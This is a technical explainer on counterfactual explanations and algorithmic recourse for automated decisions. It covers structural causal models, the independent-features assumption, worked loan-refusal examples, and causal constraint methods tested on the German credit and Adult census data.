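# Causal reasoning and the plausibility of counterfactual explanations

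## Counterfactual explanations and causal models: the basics

A counterfactual explanation states how the facts about a person would have had to differ for an automated system to reach a different decision. The usual example is credit. A bank runs a loan application through a predictive model, a program that has learned from past borrowers to sort new ones into good and bad risks. The model takes a set of inputs, called features, such as salary, savings and age, and returns a decision. If the model rejects the application, the bank might tell the applicant, "If your savings had been higher, you would have been approved."

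Read as a statement about the model, the sentence means that the model would approve the same row if the number in the savings column were larger. Anyone with access to the model can check that by entering the altered row. Read as advice, it means that the applicant should save more and apply again. Rerunning the model can't settle whether that is good advice, because the answer also depends on where the money comes from and what else about the applicant changes by the time they have it. A second job would raise their income as well as their savings, and a loan from a relative might add to their debts.

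Algorithmic recourse, or just recourse, refers to the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. In *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022) distinguish explaining a decision, such as a refused loan, from advising the applicant. An explanation identifies a profile that would have led to the loan, while advice identifies actions that would have led the applicant to that profile. Finding the profile requires knowing only how the model's inputs relate to its prediction, but finding the actions also requires knowing how the inputs causally affect each other.

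### Two early searches

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations during a legal dispute over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Their point was that a company could tell people something useful without disclosing how its model works inside. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what they could change to get a better one. To find such an explanation they solved

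$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's actual data, $x'$ the altered data, $f$ the model and $y'$ the output the person would like. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from $y'$, and $d$ is the distance between $x$ and $x'$. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. In practice, the search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search changes only the input, with the model fixed, so the result is roughly the nearest input that changes the decision.

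"Nearest" depends on the distance, and Wachter and colleagues suggested

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how widely people in the data differ on feature $k$. A change counts for little in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

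The formula does not consider whether anyone could make the change. In one of their tests, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For the black students in their examples, the counterfactuals included being white. This is useful evidence that the model's prediction depends on race, but it is useless as advice because students can't change their race.

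Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the search around advice instead. They worked with linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and looked for

$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

The vector $a$ lists the changes, $+1$ stands for approval, and $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to a person with data $x$. These actions cannot change immutable features. They can add a doctorate but not remove one, and they can change the number of credit cards only by whole numbers. They measured cost using changes in population percentiles, and one of their cost functions assigns a higher cost to moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than from the 50th to the 55th.

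Their solver either finds the easiest action or proves that no action in $A(x)$ works. The 2017 search can't prove this, so if it returns a change of race, some achievable change may still exist. Ustun and colleagues used such proofs to audit models on data from 30,000 credit card customers. They found models that left some people no way to reverse a refusal, and traced this to a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan. A feature recording only recent defaults would have left these people a way to reverse it.

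Later methods mostly add terms and constraints to these two formulations. The legal idea has held up fairly well. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, and that giving them only the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.

### Valid, feasible, plausible, causally consistent

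A counterfactual can go wrong in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

A counterfactual explanation is valid if it changes the model's decision. The 2017 formula penalises a miss but does not rule it out, so a search that stops while $\lambda$ is still small can return a point just short of approval. An applicant could then reach the savings figure the bank named and still be refused.

An action is feasible if the person can carry it out. Giving up a doctorate, for example, is not feasible, even if a model favours applicants without one.

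A counterfactual is plausible if it describes a believable person or situation. When Wachter and colleagues tried a cruder distance measure that ignored the features' different scales on the law students, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to below zero.

Causal consistency is harder to judge from the data alone. A counterfactual is causally consistent if it includes the effects that each changed feature has on other features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. The explanation given to an applicant is that they need a higher income, with length of employment unchanged. If they move to a better-paid job, their length of employment drops, and the higher income may no longer be enough. If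 they wait for a raise, their length of employment grows in the meantime, and a smaller raise than the one in the explanation might be enough. The counterfactual is valid, and many real people may resemble it, but neither of these obvious ways to earn more would produce it.

Authors draw these distinctions differently. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) counts causal constraints as part of feasibility and keeps plausibility separate, while *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists plausibility, actionability and causality as three properties. A more important difference concerns the training data, the past cases from which the model learned. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes the common requirement that a counterfactual lie where the data are dense, and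 takes this to ensure that the proposed change is both realistic and feasible.

A counterfactual in a dense region of the data can reasonably be called realistic, but it is not necessarily feasible. Many people have profiles in that region, but a dataset of this kind is a snapshot of different people and doesn't record anyone moving from one profile to another. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Students from other countries with the same field and academic record do get visas. The counterfactual "the same student, born elsewhere" is therefore plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born.

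The obstacle can be less obvious than birthplace. An applicant may resemble many successful borrowers in everything except their credit score, which they can change only indirectly, such as by paying debts regularly. Conversely, someone can take steps entirely within their power and end up with a combination of features so rare that the model can't classify it with much confidence.

### A causal model with two variables

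To state what "carries its effects with it" means, researchers borrow a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a background variable. Take the applicant's salary $X_1$ and savings $X_2$, and suppose that people save partly according to what they earn:

$$X_1 := U_1,\qquad X_2 := f_2(X_1)+U_2$$

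The function $f_2$ gives the savings expected from a given salary. The background variables $U_1$ and $U_2$ stand for unobserved influences that the model's other variables do not determine. For savings, these could be thrift, an inheritance or an expensive divorce. The sign $:=$ means that salary helps to produce savings and that the equation can't be rearranged to make savings produce salary. The causal graph shows these relationships with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Here the only arrow runs from salary to savings, so savings is a feature downstream of salary.

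An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, replacing that variable's usual equation and leaving the others unchanged. If someone sets the salary to a new value $a$, written $do(X_1:=a)$, the savings equation still holds, so savings change too. If someone sets the savings instead, the intervention replaces the savings equation and removes the arrow into savings, and the salary stays the same.

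Data alone would not reveal this asymmetry. Applicants with large savings tend to have large salaries, so a search for typical people with large savings will turn up high earners, even though adding to someone's savings does not raise their salary.

A structural counterfactual is the set of values that one individual's features would take after an intervention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes Pearl's standard three-step method for computing it. The steps for a change of salary are as follows.

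1. Infer the background variables from what is known about the person (abduction). With observed values $x_1$ and $x_2$, this gives $u_1=x_1$ and $u_2=x_2-f_2(x_1)$. The number $u_2$ is how much more or less this applicant has saved than their salary would suggest.
2. Intervene (action). Replace the salary equation with $X_1:=a$ and leave the savings equation alone.
3. Recompute (prediction). Put the inferred $u_2$ back into the equations, so that savings become $f_2(a)+u_2$.

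Substituting the first step into the last gives

$$x_2^{*}=x_2+f_2(a)-f_2(x_1)$$

The new savings are the old savings plus the difference the new salary makes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the same rule for any number of features. If nobody intervenes on a feature, its new value is its old value plus the change in what its direct causes contribute.

The background variables have to stay fixed because they describe the situation of one particular individual, which, as *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) explains, must be the same in the real and the imagined world. A thrifty applicant with a higher salary is still thrifty. (Von Kügelgen and colleagues also formalise the opposite choice, backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the equations and change the background variables.)

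The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that these steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model, and that the answers depend strongly on the details of that model, including how the background variables enter. Two analysts with different equations for savings can give the same applicant different answers. The subtraction in the first step also works only because $U_2$ is an additive term. When the data don't determine the background variables, abduction yields a probability distribution over their possible values, and the prediction is also a distribution.

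### The independent-features assumption

Both early searches skip all this. They alter some entries in the row, leave the others alone, and feed the result to the model. This amounts to assuming that any feature can change without affecting another, which is called the independent-features assumption. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which uses the name "independently manipulable features", draws it as a causal graph in which every feature has an arrow to the prediction and there are no other arrows.

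Karimi and colleagues proved in 2020 that a person who makes exactly the changes in a counterfactual will, in general, reach the profile it describes only if none of the changed features causally affects any other feature. Otherwise, the person would also have to keep the affected features from changing. For example, an applicant advised to raise their salary would have to stop their savings from growing with it. This can take extra effort, which the usual cost functions leave out, and is sometimes impossible.

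Wachter and colleagues included in their definition of a counterfactual explanation the condition that all other variables remain constant, and they themselves called this independence assumption naive. They defended it on two grounds. First, people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. If a bank has mistyped someone's savings, for example, correcting the figure does not change their salary. Second, accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. Their example was a model of diabetes risk with inputs such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and they doubted that anyone could be required to spell out how those inputs depend on each other.

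These are good defences of counterfactuals as facts about a model. They are much weaker defences of using counterfactuals to tell people what to change, because whether that advice works depends on how the features affect one another. Causal models are hard to build, but that doesn't make the features independent, though it may explain why the assumption of independence has lasted. According to *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026), most existing methods still rely on this assumption and often make implausible recommendations as a result.

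Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera also questioned the name. "Counterfactual" is a term from causal reasoning, and these methods use no causal knowledge, so the three thought "contrastive explanations" was more appropriate. Such an explanation answers the question "why a refusal rather than an approval?" by comparing two rows of inputs, but it doesn't show how anyone could get from the first row to the second. The 2022 survey, which all three co-wrote, uses "counterfactual" more broadly. It accepts that contrastive explanations and recommended actions can both count as counterfactual, since each changes something in the history of the decision. It distinguishes them by how far back the change goes, to the model's inputs for explanations and to the causes of those inputs for actions.

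## Two loan refusals: advice that costs too much and advice that fails

Changing one feature can change others, which sometimes helps the applicant and sometimes cancels out the effort. Two simple loan examples show both cases. Each has only two features and a fully known lending rule, so we can calculate exactly how wrong the advice is.

### A raise that also increases savings

Karimi and colleagues describe an applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a bank balance of \$25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves anyone whose total is at least \$225,000. This applicant's total is \$75,000 + 5 × \$25,000 = \$200,000, so the lender refuses the loan.

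A search that treats the features as independent can close the gap of 25,000 by raising the balance by \$5,000, since the balance is multiplied by five, or by raising the salary by \$25,000. The applicant would then hear "you would have been approved with \$30,000 in the bank" or "you would have been approved with a salary of \$100,000".

People in this example, however, save 30% of what they earn:

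$$X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 + U_2$$

For a salary of \$75,000, the equation predicts a balance of \$22,500. The applicant has \$25,000, so their background variable is \$2,500, and they keep this surplus whatever they earn. If their salary rises to \$85,000, their balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = \$28,000, which is enough for approval.

| Change | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
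| None | \$75,000 | \$25,000 | \$200,000 |
| Balance raised directly | \$75,000 | \$30,000 | \$225,000 |
| Salary raised, balance assumed fixed | \$100,000 | \$25,000 | \$225,000 |
| Salary raised, balance follows | \$85,000 | \$28,000 | \$225,000 |

Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points to this applicant's total. The independent-features assumption includes only one of those points, so the recommended raise is 2.5 times as large as necessary. An applicant who reached \$100,000 would get the loan, since their balance would have grown to \$32,500 and their total to \$262,500. But they might have spent years working towards a bigger raise than they needed, or given up on the loan altogether.

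Karimi and colleagues also compare the \$10,000 raise with the \$5,000 deposit, and report that the deposit costs about twice as much. This looks odd, since 5,000 is less than 10,000. The explanation is that they divide each change by the range of that feature in the data:

$$\mathrm{cost}=\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|\delta_i|}{R_i}$$

Here $I$ is the set of features the person acts on, $\delta_i$ is the change they make to feature $i$, and $R_i$ is the range of that feature. The sum does not include the \$3,000 that the raise adds to the balance. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) explains that cost in a causal setting depends on the changes a person makes to causes and excludes the effects that follow.

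The scaled change is therefore $10{,}000/R_1$ for the raise and $5{,}000/R_2$ for the deposit, so the deposit's scaled change is $R_1/(2R_2)$ times the raise's. This ratio is 2 if salaries range four times as widely as balances, and 1 if they range only twice as widely. In raw dollars, the deposit is half the size of the raise.

Barocas and colleagues had already objected to scaling of this kind. Based on their own data, one lender might treat \$5,000 of income as equivalent to a year on the job while a competitor treats \$10,000 as equivalent, and the two might then give the same person different explanations. The spread of other people's salaries also reveals little about how hard it would be for this applicant to get a raise. Beretta adds that the usual distances ignore where a person starts, so a raise of \$700 a month counts as equally hard for someone earning \$8,000 a month and someone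 earning \$1,200. Measuring changes in population percentiles helps with that problem, but it still counts a move down as being as hard as the same move up, even though spending money is easier than saving it, as Karimi and colleagues note in their survey.

So the "twice as much" is fragile. The comparison between the two salary figures is much more reliable, because a \$10,000 raise is easier to get than a \$25,000 raise on any sensible scale.

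### A raise that also increases spending

In the savings example, the side effect of the raise helped the applicant, but Karimi and colleagues also mention a case where a side effect might not help. A team of rice growers wants a higher yield, and a counterfactual explanation suggests a paddy at a higher altitude. But every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, and the model's prediction may not change once its input includes the lower temperature.

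They do not put numbers on the yield. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, by Drago Plečko, Collin Wang and Elias Bareinboim, works out a similar problem for a cash loan. The lender subtracts the applicant's spending from their income and approves if the gap is at least 1. The units are standardised, so an income of 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5, and the lender refuses. Income is the only feature they can change directly, and their spending depends on it:

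$$V_2 := \alpha V_1 + U_2$$

The number $\alpha$ is how much their spending rises for each unit of extra income. An analyst who makes the independent-features assumption sets $\alpha$ to zero without noticing, and tells the applicant to earn 0.5 more. In fact a raise of $\delta$ also adds $\alpha\delta$ to spending, so the applicant needs

$$(1+\delta)-(0.5+\alpha\delta)\ge 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{if }\alpha<1$$

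When $\alpha=0.5$, following the analyst's advice raises the applicant's income to 1.5 and their spending to 0.75. The gap is then 0.75, and the lender refuses again. The applicant needed a raise of 1, which would have brought their income to 2, their spending to 1 and the gap to 1.

The required raise grows quickly as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At $\alpha=0.9$ the applicant needs a raise of 5, putting them six standard deviations above the average income. At $\alpha=1$ they spend every extra unit they earn, so the gap stays at 0.5 however large the raise. Above 1, each raise makes the gap smaller, so no raise can work. In the model, a pay cut would then widen the gap, but Barocas and colleagues cite earning less as the common-sense example of something an explanation should never recommend.

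The same line of algebra covers both loans. Suppose a lender gives income a weight of $w_1$ and the other feature a weight of $w_2$, and suppose each unit of income adds $\beta$ to the other feature. A raise of $\delta$ then changes the total by

$$(w_1+w_2\beta)\,\delta$$

while the independent-features assumption predicts a change of only $w_1\delta$. For savings the bracket is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, and for spending it is $1-\alpha$. If the side effect counts in the applicant's favour, the advice demands too much, and if it counts against them, the advice demands too little or can't work at all. The lender can read $w_1$ and $w_2$ off its own model. It can't read off $\beta$, which is a fact about how people handle their money.

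*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that people may have to change more features than necessary under the assumption, besides facing higher cost and failed advice.

The advice to earn 0.5 more could still work for someone who can hold their spending at 0.5 while their income grows. The applicant in the example can't do this because income is the only feature they can change. Plenty of real people could if someone told them to, but a counterfactual explanation usually lists only the features that should change. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant may not know which other features to keep constant, or even that the lender looks at them.

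### Searching for actions instead of profiles

Karimi and colleagues propose a different search, which they call recourse through minimal interventions. Ustun and colleagues had looked for the cheapest change $a$ for which the model approves the altered row $x+a$. The new search replaces $x+a$ with a structural counterfactual:

$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(x^{*}(a)\bigr)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

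Here $a$ is an intervention, such as $do(X_1:=85{,}000)$, and $x^{*}(a)$ is the profile the person would have after it, calculated by abduction, action and prediction. For each candidate action, the search calculates this profile and checks whether the model would approve it. The search can also require the profile to be plausible.

Beretta compares this to a mountaineer looking for a refuge for the night. The nearest refuge in a straight line may be hard to reach, and someone with a map might choose one that is farther away but quicker to get to. In the savings example, if salaries range four times as widely as balances, the profile with \$85,000 and \$28,000 is slightly farther from the applicant's current profile than the one with \$75,000 and \$30,000. But it takes half the effort to reach, because the higher salary also raises the balance.

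Karimi and colleagues proved two propositions about the old and the new search. The first is that people who make exactly the changes in a counterfactual explanation will in general reach the profile it describes if and only if the changed features have no downstream features except ones that are also being changed.

The proof has three cases. If the person sets a feature directly, it takes the value given in the explanation. If a feature is not downstream of anything they changed, its causes are unchanged, so it keeps its old value, which is also its value in the explanation. But if a feature is downstream and the person leaves it alone, it shifts by the change in what its causes contribute, although the explanation lists it at its old value. The profiles therefore match only if there are no features of this third kind. The result is stated "in general" because there are exceptions, such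 as an equation with flat steps. If people saved more only after their salary passed certain thresholds, a small raise might not affect their savings.

In the savings example, no other feature depends on the balance, so an applicant who deposits \$5,000 ends up with exactly the profile described. The only possible complaint about that advice is its cost. Raising a salary to \$100,000 also increases the applicant's balance, so the resulting profile differs from the one described.

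An applicant can miss the profile and still get the loan, though. The applicant with \$100,000 does so with 37,500 points to spare, while the applicant whose spending rises also misses the profile but is refused. The proposition shows when a counterfactual explanation comes with a guarantee. Without one, someone has to work out the outcome for the particular case.

A person could try to restore the guarantee by returning each downstream feature to its old value. Beretta explains that this can take many corrections, because each corrected feature may affect others that then need correcting too.

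The second proposition is that if an action taken from a counterfactual explanation is feasible and reverses the decision, the lowest-cost intervention costs no more than that action. The proof is that the action is itself a candidate in the new search, so the minimum cost over all candidates can't be higher than the cost of that action.

This holds for any measure of cost, as long as both searches use the same one and the causal model is correct. The saving can be zero, however. If the applicant counts cost in raw dollars, both searches recommend the \$5,000 deposit.

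Karimi and colleagues require the action to reverse the decision. They write this condition as the model approving the counterfactual profile, but the proof works only if the model approves the profile the action actually produces. In the spending example with $\alpha=0.5$, the analyst's raise of 0.5 costs half as much as the lowest-cost intervention that works, a raise of 1. The model would approve the profile the analyst had in mind, with an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.5. But the raise doesn't produce that profile, and it costs less only because it doesn't reverse the decision.

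### A test on German credit data

Karimi and colleagues estimated the savings on real records from a public dataset of German loan applicants. They used four features: gender, age, credit amount and repayment period. In their causal graph, gender and age affect the credit amount, which affects the repayment period. They estimated the equations by linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships. To predict which customers were risky, they used either logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, or a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions.

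The model classified one applicant, a 32-year-old man with a loan of \$1,938 over 24 months, as risky. The older method recommended that he be 38, with everything else the same. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and borrow \$800 less, which, according to the fitted equations, would shorten his repayment period to 22 months. By the range-based measure, this took 42% less effort than the older method's recommendation.

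They then repeated the comparison for 50 people the model had rejected. On average, the older method's recommendations required 39% more effort (±24) when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more (±8) when it was a decision tree.

These differences are large, but the second proposition had already guaranteed that the new method's cost would be no higher. The test could therefore only show how much lower it was, and that figure depends heavily on how cost is measured. A 42% reduction means that waiting one year and borrowing \$800 less has 58% of the cost of waiting six years, or about the same cost as waiting three and a half years. So the measure treats borrowing \$800 less as equivalent to waiting another two and a half years. Some applicants might agree, but a man who needs the full \$1,938 to replace a boiler probably would not, because the recommended loan is 41% smaller.

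Ageing is also a strange thing to count as an action. Karimi and colleagues rightly allow age only to increase, but getting older takes no effort. Over six years of waiting, a person's job, income and debts are all likely to change, and the model includes none of these. The older recommendation also has a problem within the model's own graph, where age affects the amount of credit. By the first proposition, waiting six years would therefore not in general lead to the promised profile of a 38-year-old with the same \$1,938 loan.

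The equations are also a weak point. A regression line describes how loan amounts and repayment periods vary together across different people. Reading it as the effect of borrowing less assumes that there are no hidden common causes, meaning unmeasured factors that influence both features. The purpose of the loan could easily be one, since people may borrow more, and for longer, to buy a car than a washing machine. If that explains part of the pattern, a man who borrows \$800 less for the same car may not shorten his repayment period as the line predicts. Beretta warns that assuming away hidden causes often produces unrealistic models.

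Karimi and colleagues present the test as an illustration. It shows that the calculation can be done on ordinary credit data and that the two methods can give very different advice. It can't show that the less demanding advice would have worked, because nobody in the test carried out any of the recommendations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* reports that no method can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations.

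### What people can change, and how

In the German test, the search could not change the repayment period directly, but the period could change as a result of borrowing less. The independent-features assumption rules this out. If no feature affects any other, a feature can change only when someone acts on it, so every feature is either open to action or fixed.

When features affect each other, some can be changed only through their causes. A credit score, for example, can be changed only through causes such as regular debt payments. This puts it between a birthplace, which is immutable, and a bank balance, which is directly actionable.

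The search has to treat these features differently. For a credit score, Karimi and colleagues forbid direct interventions but let the score change in response to everything else. For an immutable feature, they also forbid interventions on its causes, because the equations would otherwise change the feature too. Directly actionable features can also have conditions. For example, a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, and a patient may have to get their blood pressure under control before they can have heart surgery.

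Putting a feature in the wrong category can change whether an applicant has any recourse. In the spending example, spending can change only through income, so an applicant with $\alpha\ge 1$ has no acceptable way to get the loan. If they could also cut their spending directly, a cut of 0.5 would be enough for any $\alpha$. The conclusion that someone has no recourse may therefore depend on a judgement about what that person can do, which the lender may be poorly placed to make.

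Actions also differ in whether they leave a feature's existing causes in place. The interventions described so far replace the feature's usual equation, which implies that an applicant who sets their balance to \$30,000 stops saving 30% of their salary. But an applicant who tops up their account with money borrowed from family would probably keep saving as before, and the loan would add to those savings.

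An additive intervention covers this case. It leaves the equation in place and adds something to the result. If $f_i$ is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's causes, the new values are

$$\text{replacing:}\quad x_i^{*}=x_i+\delta_i$$

$$\text{adding:}\quad x_i^{*}=x_i+\delta_i+f_i(\text{new causes})-f_i(\text{old causes})$$

The two formulas give the same answer unless the causes change too. Suppose the applicant from the savings example gets a \$5,000 raise and also receives \$2,500 from their family. If the family money adds to their usual saving, their balance becomes 25,000 + 1,500 + 2,500 = \$29,000. Their total is 80,000 + 5 × 29,000 = 225,000, and they get the loan. If the intervention replaces the saving equation, their balance is 25,000 + 2,500 = \$27,500, their total is 217,500, and the lender refuses.

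The choice between the formulas depends on the action. Injecting insulin adds to the insulin in a patient's blood while the body's own regulation continues. A climate-controlled greenhouse overrides the effect of altitude on temperature, so rice growers who built one could benefit from a higher site without the cold. Karimi and colleagues say that the choice has to be made before the search begins, based on an understanding of what the features mean.

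Additive interventions can also simplify the search for the best action. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets of features to act on, so the search can become very large. Beretta shows that if all the equations are linear and all the interventions are additive, the effects of separate actions add up. In the last example, the raise and the family money each contribute 12,500 points, whichever comes first. The search can then consider one feature at a time.

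### When one action changes several features

In all these calculations, a person changes particular features and the equations compute the effects on the others. Barocas and colleagues object that real actions often don't correspond to features in this way. In their lending example, a new job raises the applicant's income and resets their length of employment, while waiting for a raise increases both.

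Adding an arrow from income to length of employment in a causal graph would not solve this. The same increase in income would have to shorten employment in one case and come with longer employment in the other, and no single equation linking the two features can do both. The action causes both changes, but it is not a feature in the lender's model. The objection therefore applies to causal recourse as well as to the older searches, if every intervention is supposed to act on one feature at a time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of how predictions alter the things they predict, likewise treats features as things people change only through actions, any of which might affect several features.

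Karimi and colleagues accept the point. They describe a job change as a "fat-hand" intervention, meaning one that affects several variables at once, and leave the details to later work. Their framework already provides part of the solution, since an intervention can set income and length of employment together. Their cost formula is less suitable because it adds up the changes feature by feature, so it would count the applicant's lost years of employment as a change that took separate effort.

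A better approach starts from the actions. Beretta defines an action as any function that turns one profile into another, and assigns the cost to the action itself. "Take a better-paid job" can then be a single action that raises income and sets length of employment to zero, with one cost for both changes.

*Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions* (2019) had already presented a system of this kind. Its actions for a German loan model include "Adjust Loan Period", which changes the loan's duration and the amount of credit while keeping their ratio constant. The user can define a separate cost function for each action. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) compared feature-level counterfactuals with ones built from higher-level actions and found that the higher-level ones modify more features.

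Defining the actions by hand doesn't remove the uncertainty about their effects. If the 32-year-old man borrows \$800 less and the ratio of amount to duration stays the same, his repayment period falls from 24 months to about 14. Under the regression equations, it falls to 22. Both are reasonable descriptions of what taking a smaller loan might mean, but they produce different profiles, and a model could approve one and refuse the other.

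Someone also has to know which actions are available. Barocas and colleagues doubt that a lender can list them all in advance, and people can often change a feature in ways the lender never intended, including ways of gaming the model. The time an action takes matters too. In one of their examples, an applicant could qualify for credit with either \$5,000 more income or six more months of employment. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant needn't pursue it to qualify, since staying in the job that long would be enough.

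## A degree without ageing: adding causal rules to the search

The search for minimal interventions requires an equation for every feature that can change, and few datasets come with such equations. But someone who can't write equations for how age, education and occupation depend on each other still knows that a master's degree takes time to earn. Several methods add this kind of partial causal knowledge to the search.

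Researchers usually test these methods on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records from which a model learns to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. The people in the dataset aren't applying for anything, so researchers treat a prediction of high income as the decision the person wants.

One record describes a 41-year-old single man with some college education and a blue-collar job, for whom a model predicts a low income. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) used an existing method called CEM to find changes that would alter the prediction. One result gave him a master's degree and one hour less work a week but left his age at 41. Another gave him the degree and lowered his age to 40.

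CEM is already designed to keep its answers close to the data. That didn't help here because plenty of 41-year-olds have a master's degree, so the suggested profile is common even though the step to it from the original profile is impossible. Another approach requires the intermediate profiles to be common too, but it would still allow advice to become three years younger, since people one and two years younger are also common.

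### Rules on one feature and on two

The simplest rule concerns a single feature: age can't fall. Mahajan and colleagues turn it into a penalty that they add to whatever the search is already minimising:

$$-\min(0,\;x'_{\text{age}}-x_{\text{age}})$$

The penalty is zero if age rises or stays the same. Otherwise it equals the number of years lost.

The degree needs a rule that links two features:

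$$x'_{\text{edu}}>x_{\text{edu}}\;\Rightarrow\;x'_{\text{age}}>x_{\text{age}},\qquad x'_{\text{edu}}=x_{\text{edu}}\;\Rightarrow\;x'_{\text{age}}\ge x_{\text{age}}$$

Their version also prevents a person's education level from falling. More education requires a higher age, but people can grow older without studying.

Mahajan and colleagues justify this rule by treating education as a cause of age, since a degree takes years. Taken literally, that is odd, because education doesn't make people older. Both changes depend on time passing. The rule still holds, because it only specifies which changes can occur together. Much of its appeal is that an expert can supply it without determining the causal graph.

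The same vagueness limits the rule. "Older" could mean one year older, so the rule accepts a master's degree at 42 for a man who hasn't finished his bachelor's. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that rules could be probabilistic, so a higher degree within six months would count as unlikely. But then someone has to specify how long degrees take, which is most of the information needed to write the equation.

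The code also differed from the rule. For two numerical features, the method fits a straight line to the data and penalises a slope with the wrong sign. Education in the Adult data is a category, so Mahajan and colleagues replaced the rule linking it to age with two separate penalties, one for falling age and one for falling education. A master's degree at 41 incurs neither penalty, so the training never directly penalised the recommendation that motivated the rule.

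Even so, the new counterfactuals for the 41-year-old did make him older. One version of the method gave him a master's degree at 46 or 47, or white-collar work at 45 with no new degree. It also changed his marital status to married in every case and his race from "Other" to "White", because no rule prevented it.

### A distance that follows the causes

Sometimes an expert does know the equation for a few of the features. For that case, Mahajan and colleagues change the distance itself:

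$$\sum_{u\in U} d(x'_u,\,x_u)\;+\;\sum_{v\in V} d\bigl(x'_v,\;f_v(\text{new values of the causes of }v)\bigr)$$

The set $V$ contains the features with a known equation, and $U$ contains the rest. An ordinary distance compares a person's new savings with their old savings, so it penalizes any extra savings that come with a higher salary. The second sum instead compares the new savings with what the equation predicts from the new salary. Features in $U$ keep the ordinary distance, so the method still assumes that features are independent where no equation is known.

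However, the second sum leaves out the old value of the feature, and with it everything particular to the person. Suppose an applicant has \$2,500 more in the bank than the savings equation predicts, and needs a raise to \$85,000. At that salary, the distance is smallest at the \$25,500 that an average saver would have, so the extra \$2,500 is penalised. If the search met this term exactly, it would return a salary of \$90,000, since 90,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 225,000. The applicant would then need a raise of \$15,000 when \$10,000 was enough.

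Mahajan and colleagues show that the term matches the expected change once individual departures average out across people. It is therefore a reasonable way to train a generator on a whole population, but a weaker basis for advising one unusually thrifty applicant.

### The 2019 tests, and learning from feedback

They tested three versions of the method: one with the causal distance, one with simple rules and one that learns from feedback. Besides the Adult data, they used an artificial dataset with three features and a simulated one about Sangiovese grapes, each with 10,000 rows and a known causal model. All the methods, including CEM, changed the prediction almost every time. None of CEM's answers on the artificial data kept the causal rule, and about 40% did on the other two datasets. All three versions did better than CEM, and each came first on one dataset.

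Mahajan and colleagues made the Adult test deliberately hard. They kept low earners only if they were over 35 and high earners only if they were under 45, which left 15,691 records where high earners tended to be younger. A method that follows such data will tend to make people younger. The test shows that staying close to the data can break a causal rule, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with unaltered census records.

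The version that learns from feedback is for knowledge that people find hard to put into a formula. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then builds a row from them, in this case one that gets the other prediction. Someone looks at a batch of these counterfactuals and marks each as feasible or not. Training then continues with an extra term:

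$$\sum_i\Bigl(o_i-e^{-\lVert x'_i-q_i\rVert^2}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is a counterfactual that the person has judged, $o_i$ is 1 if they accepted it and 0 if they didn't, and $x'_i$ is the network's new counterfactual for the same case. The exponential is close to 1 when $x'_i$ and $q_i$ are similar, so the term moves new counterfactuals towards accepted ones and away from rejected ones.

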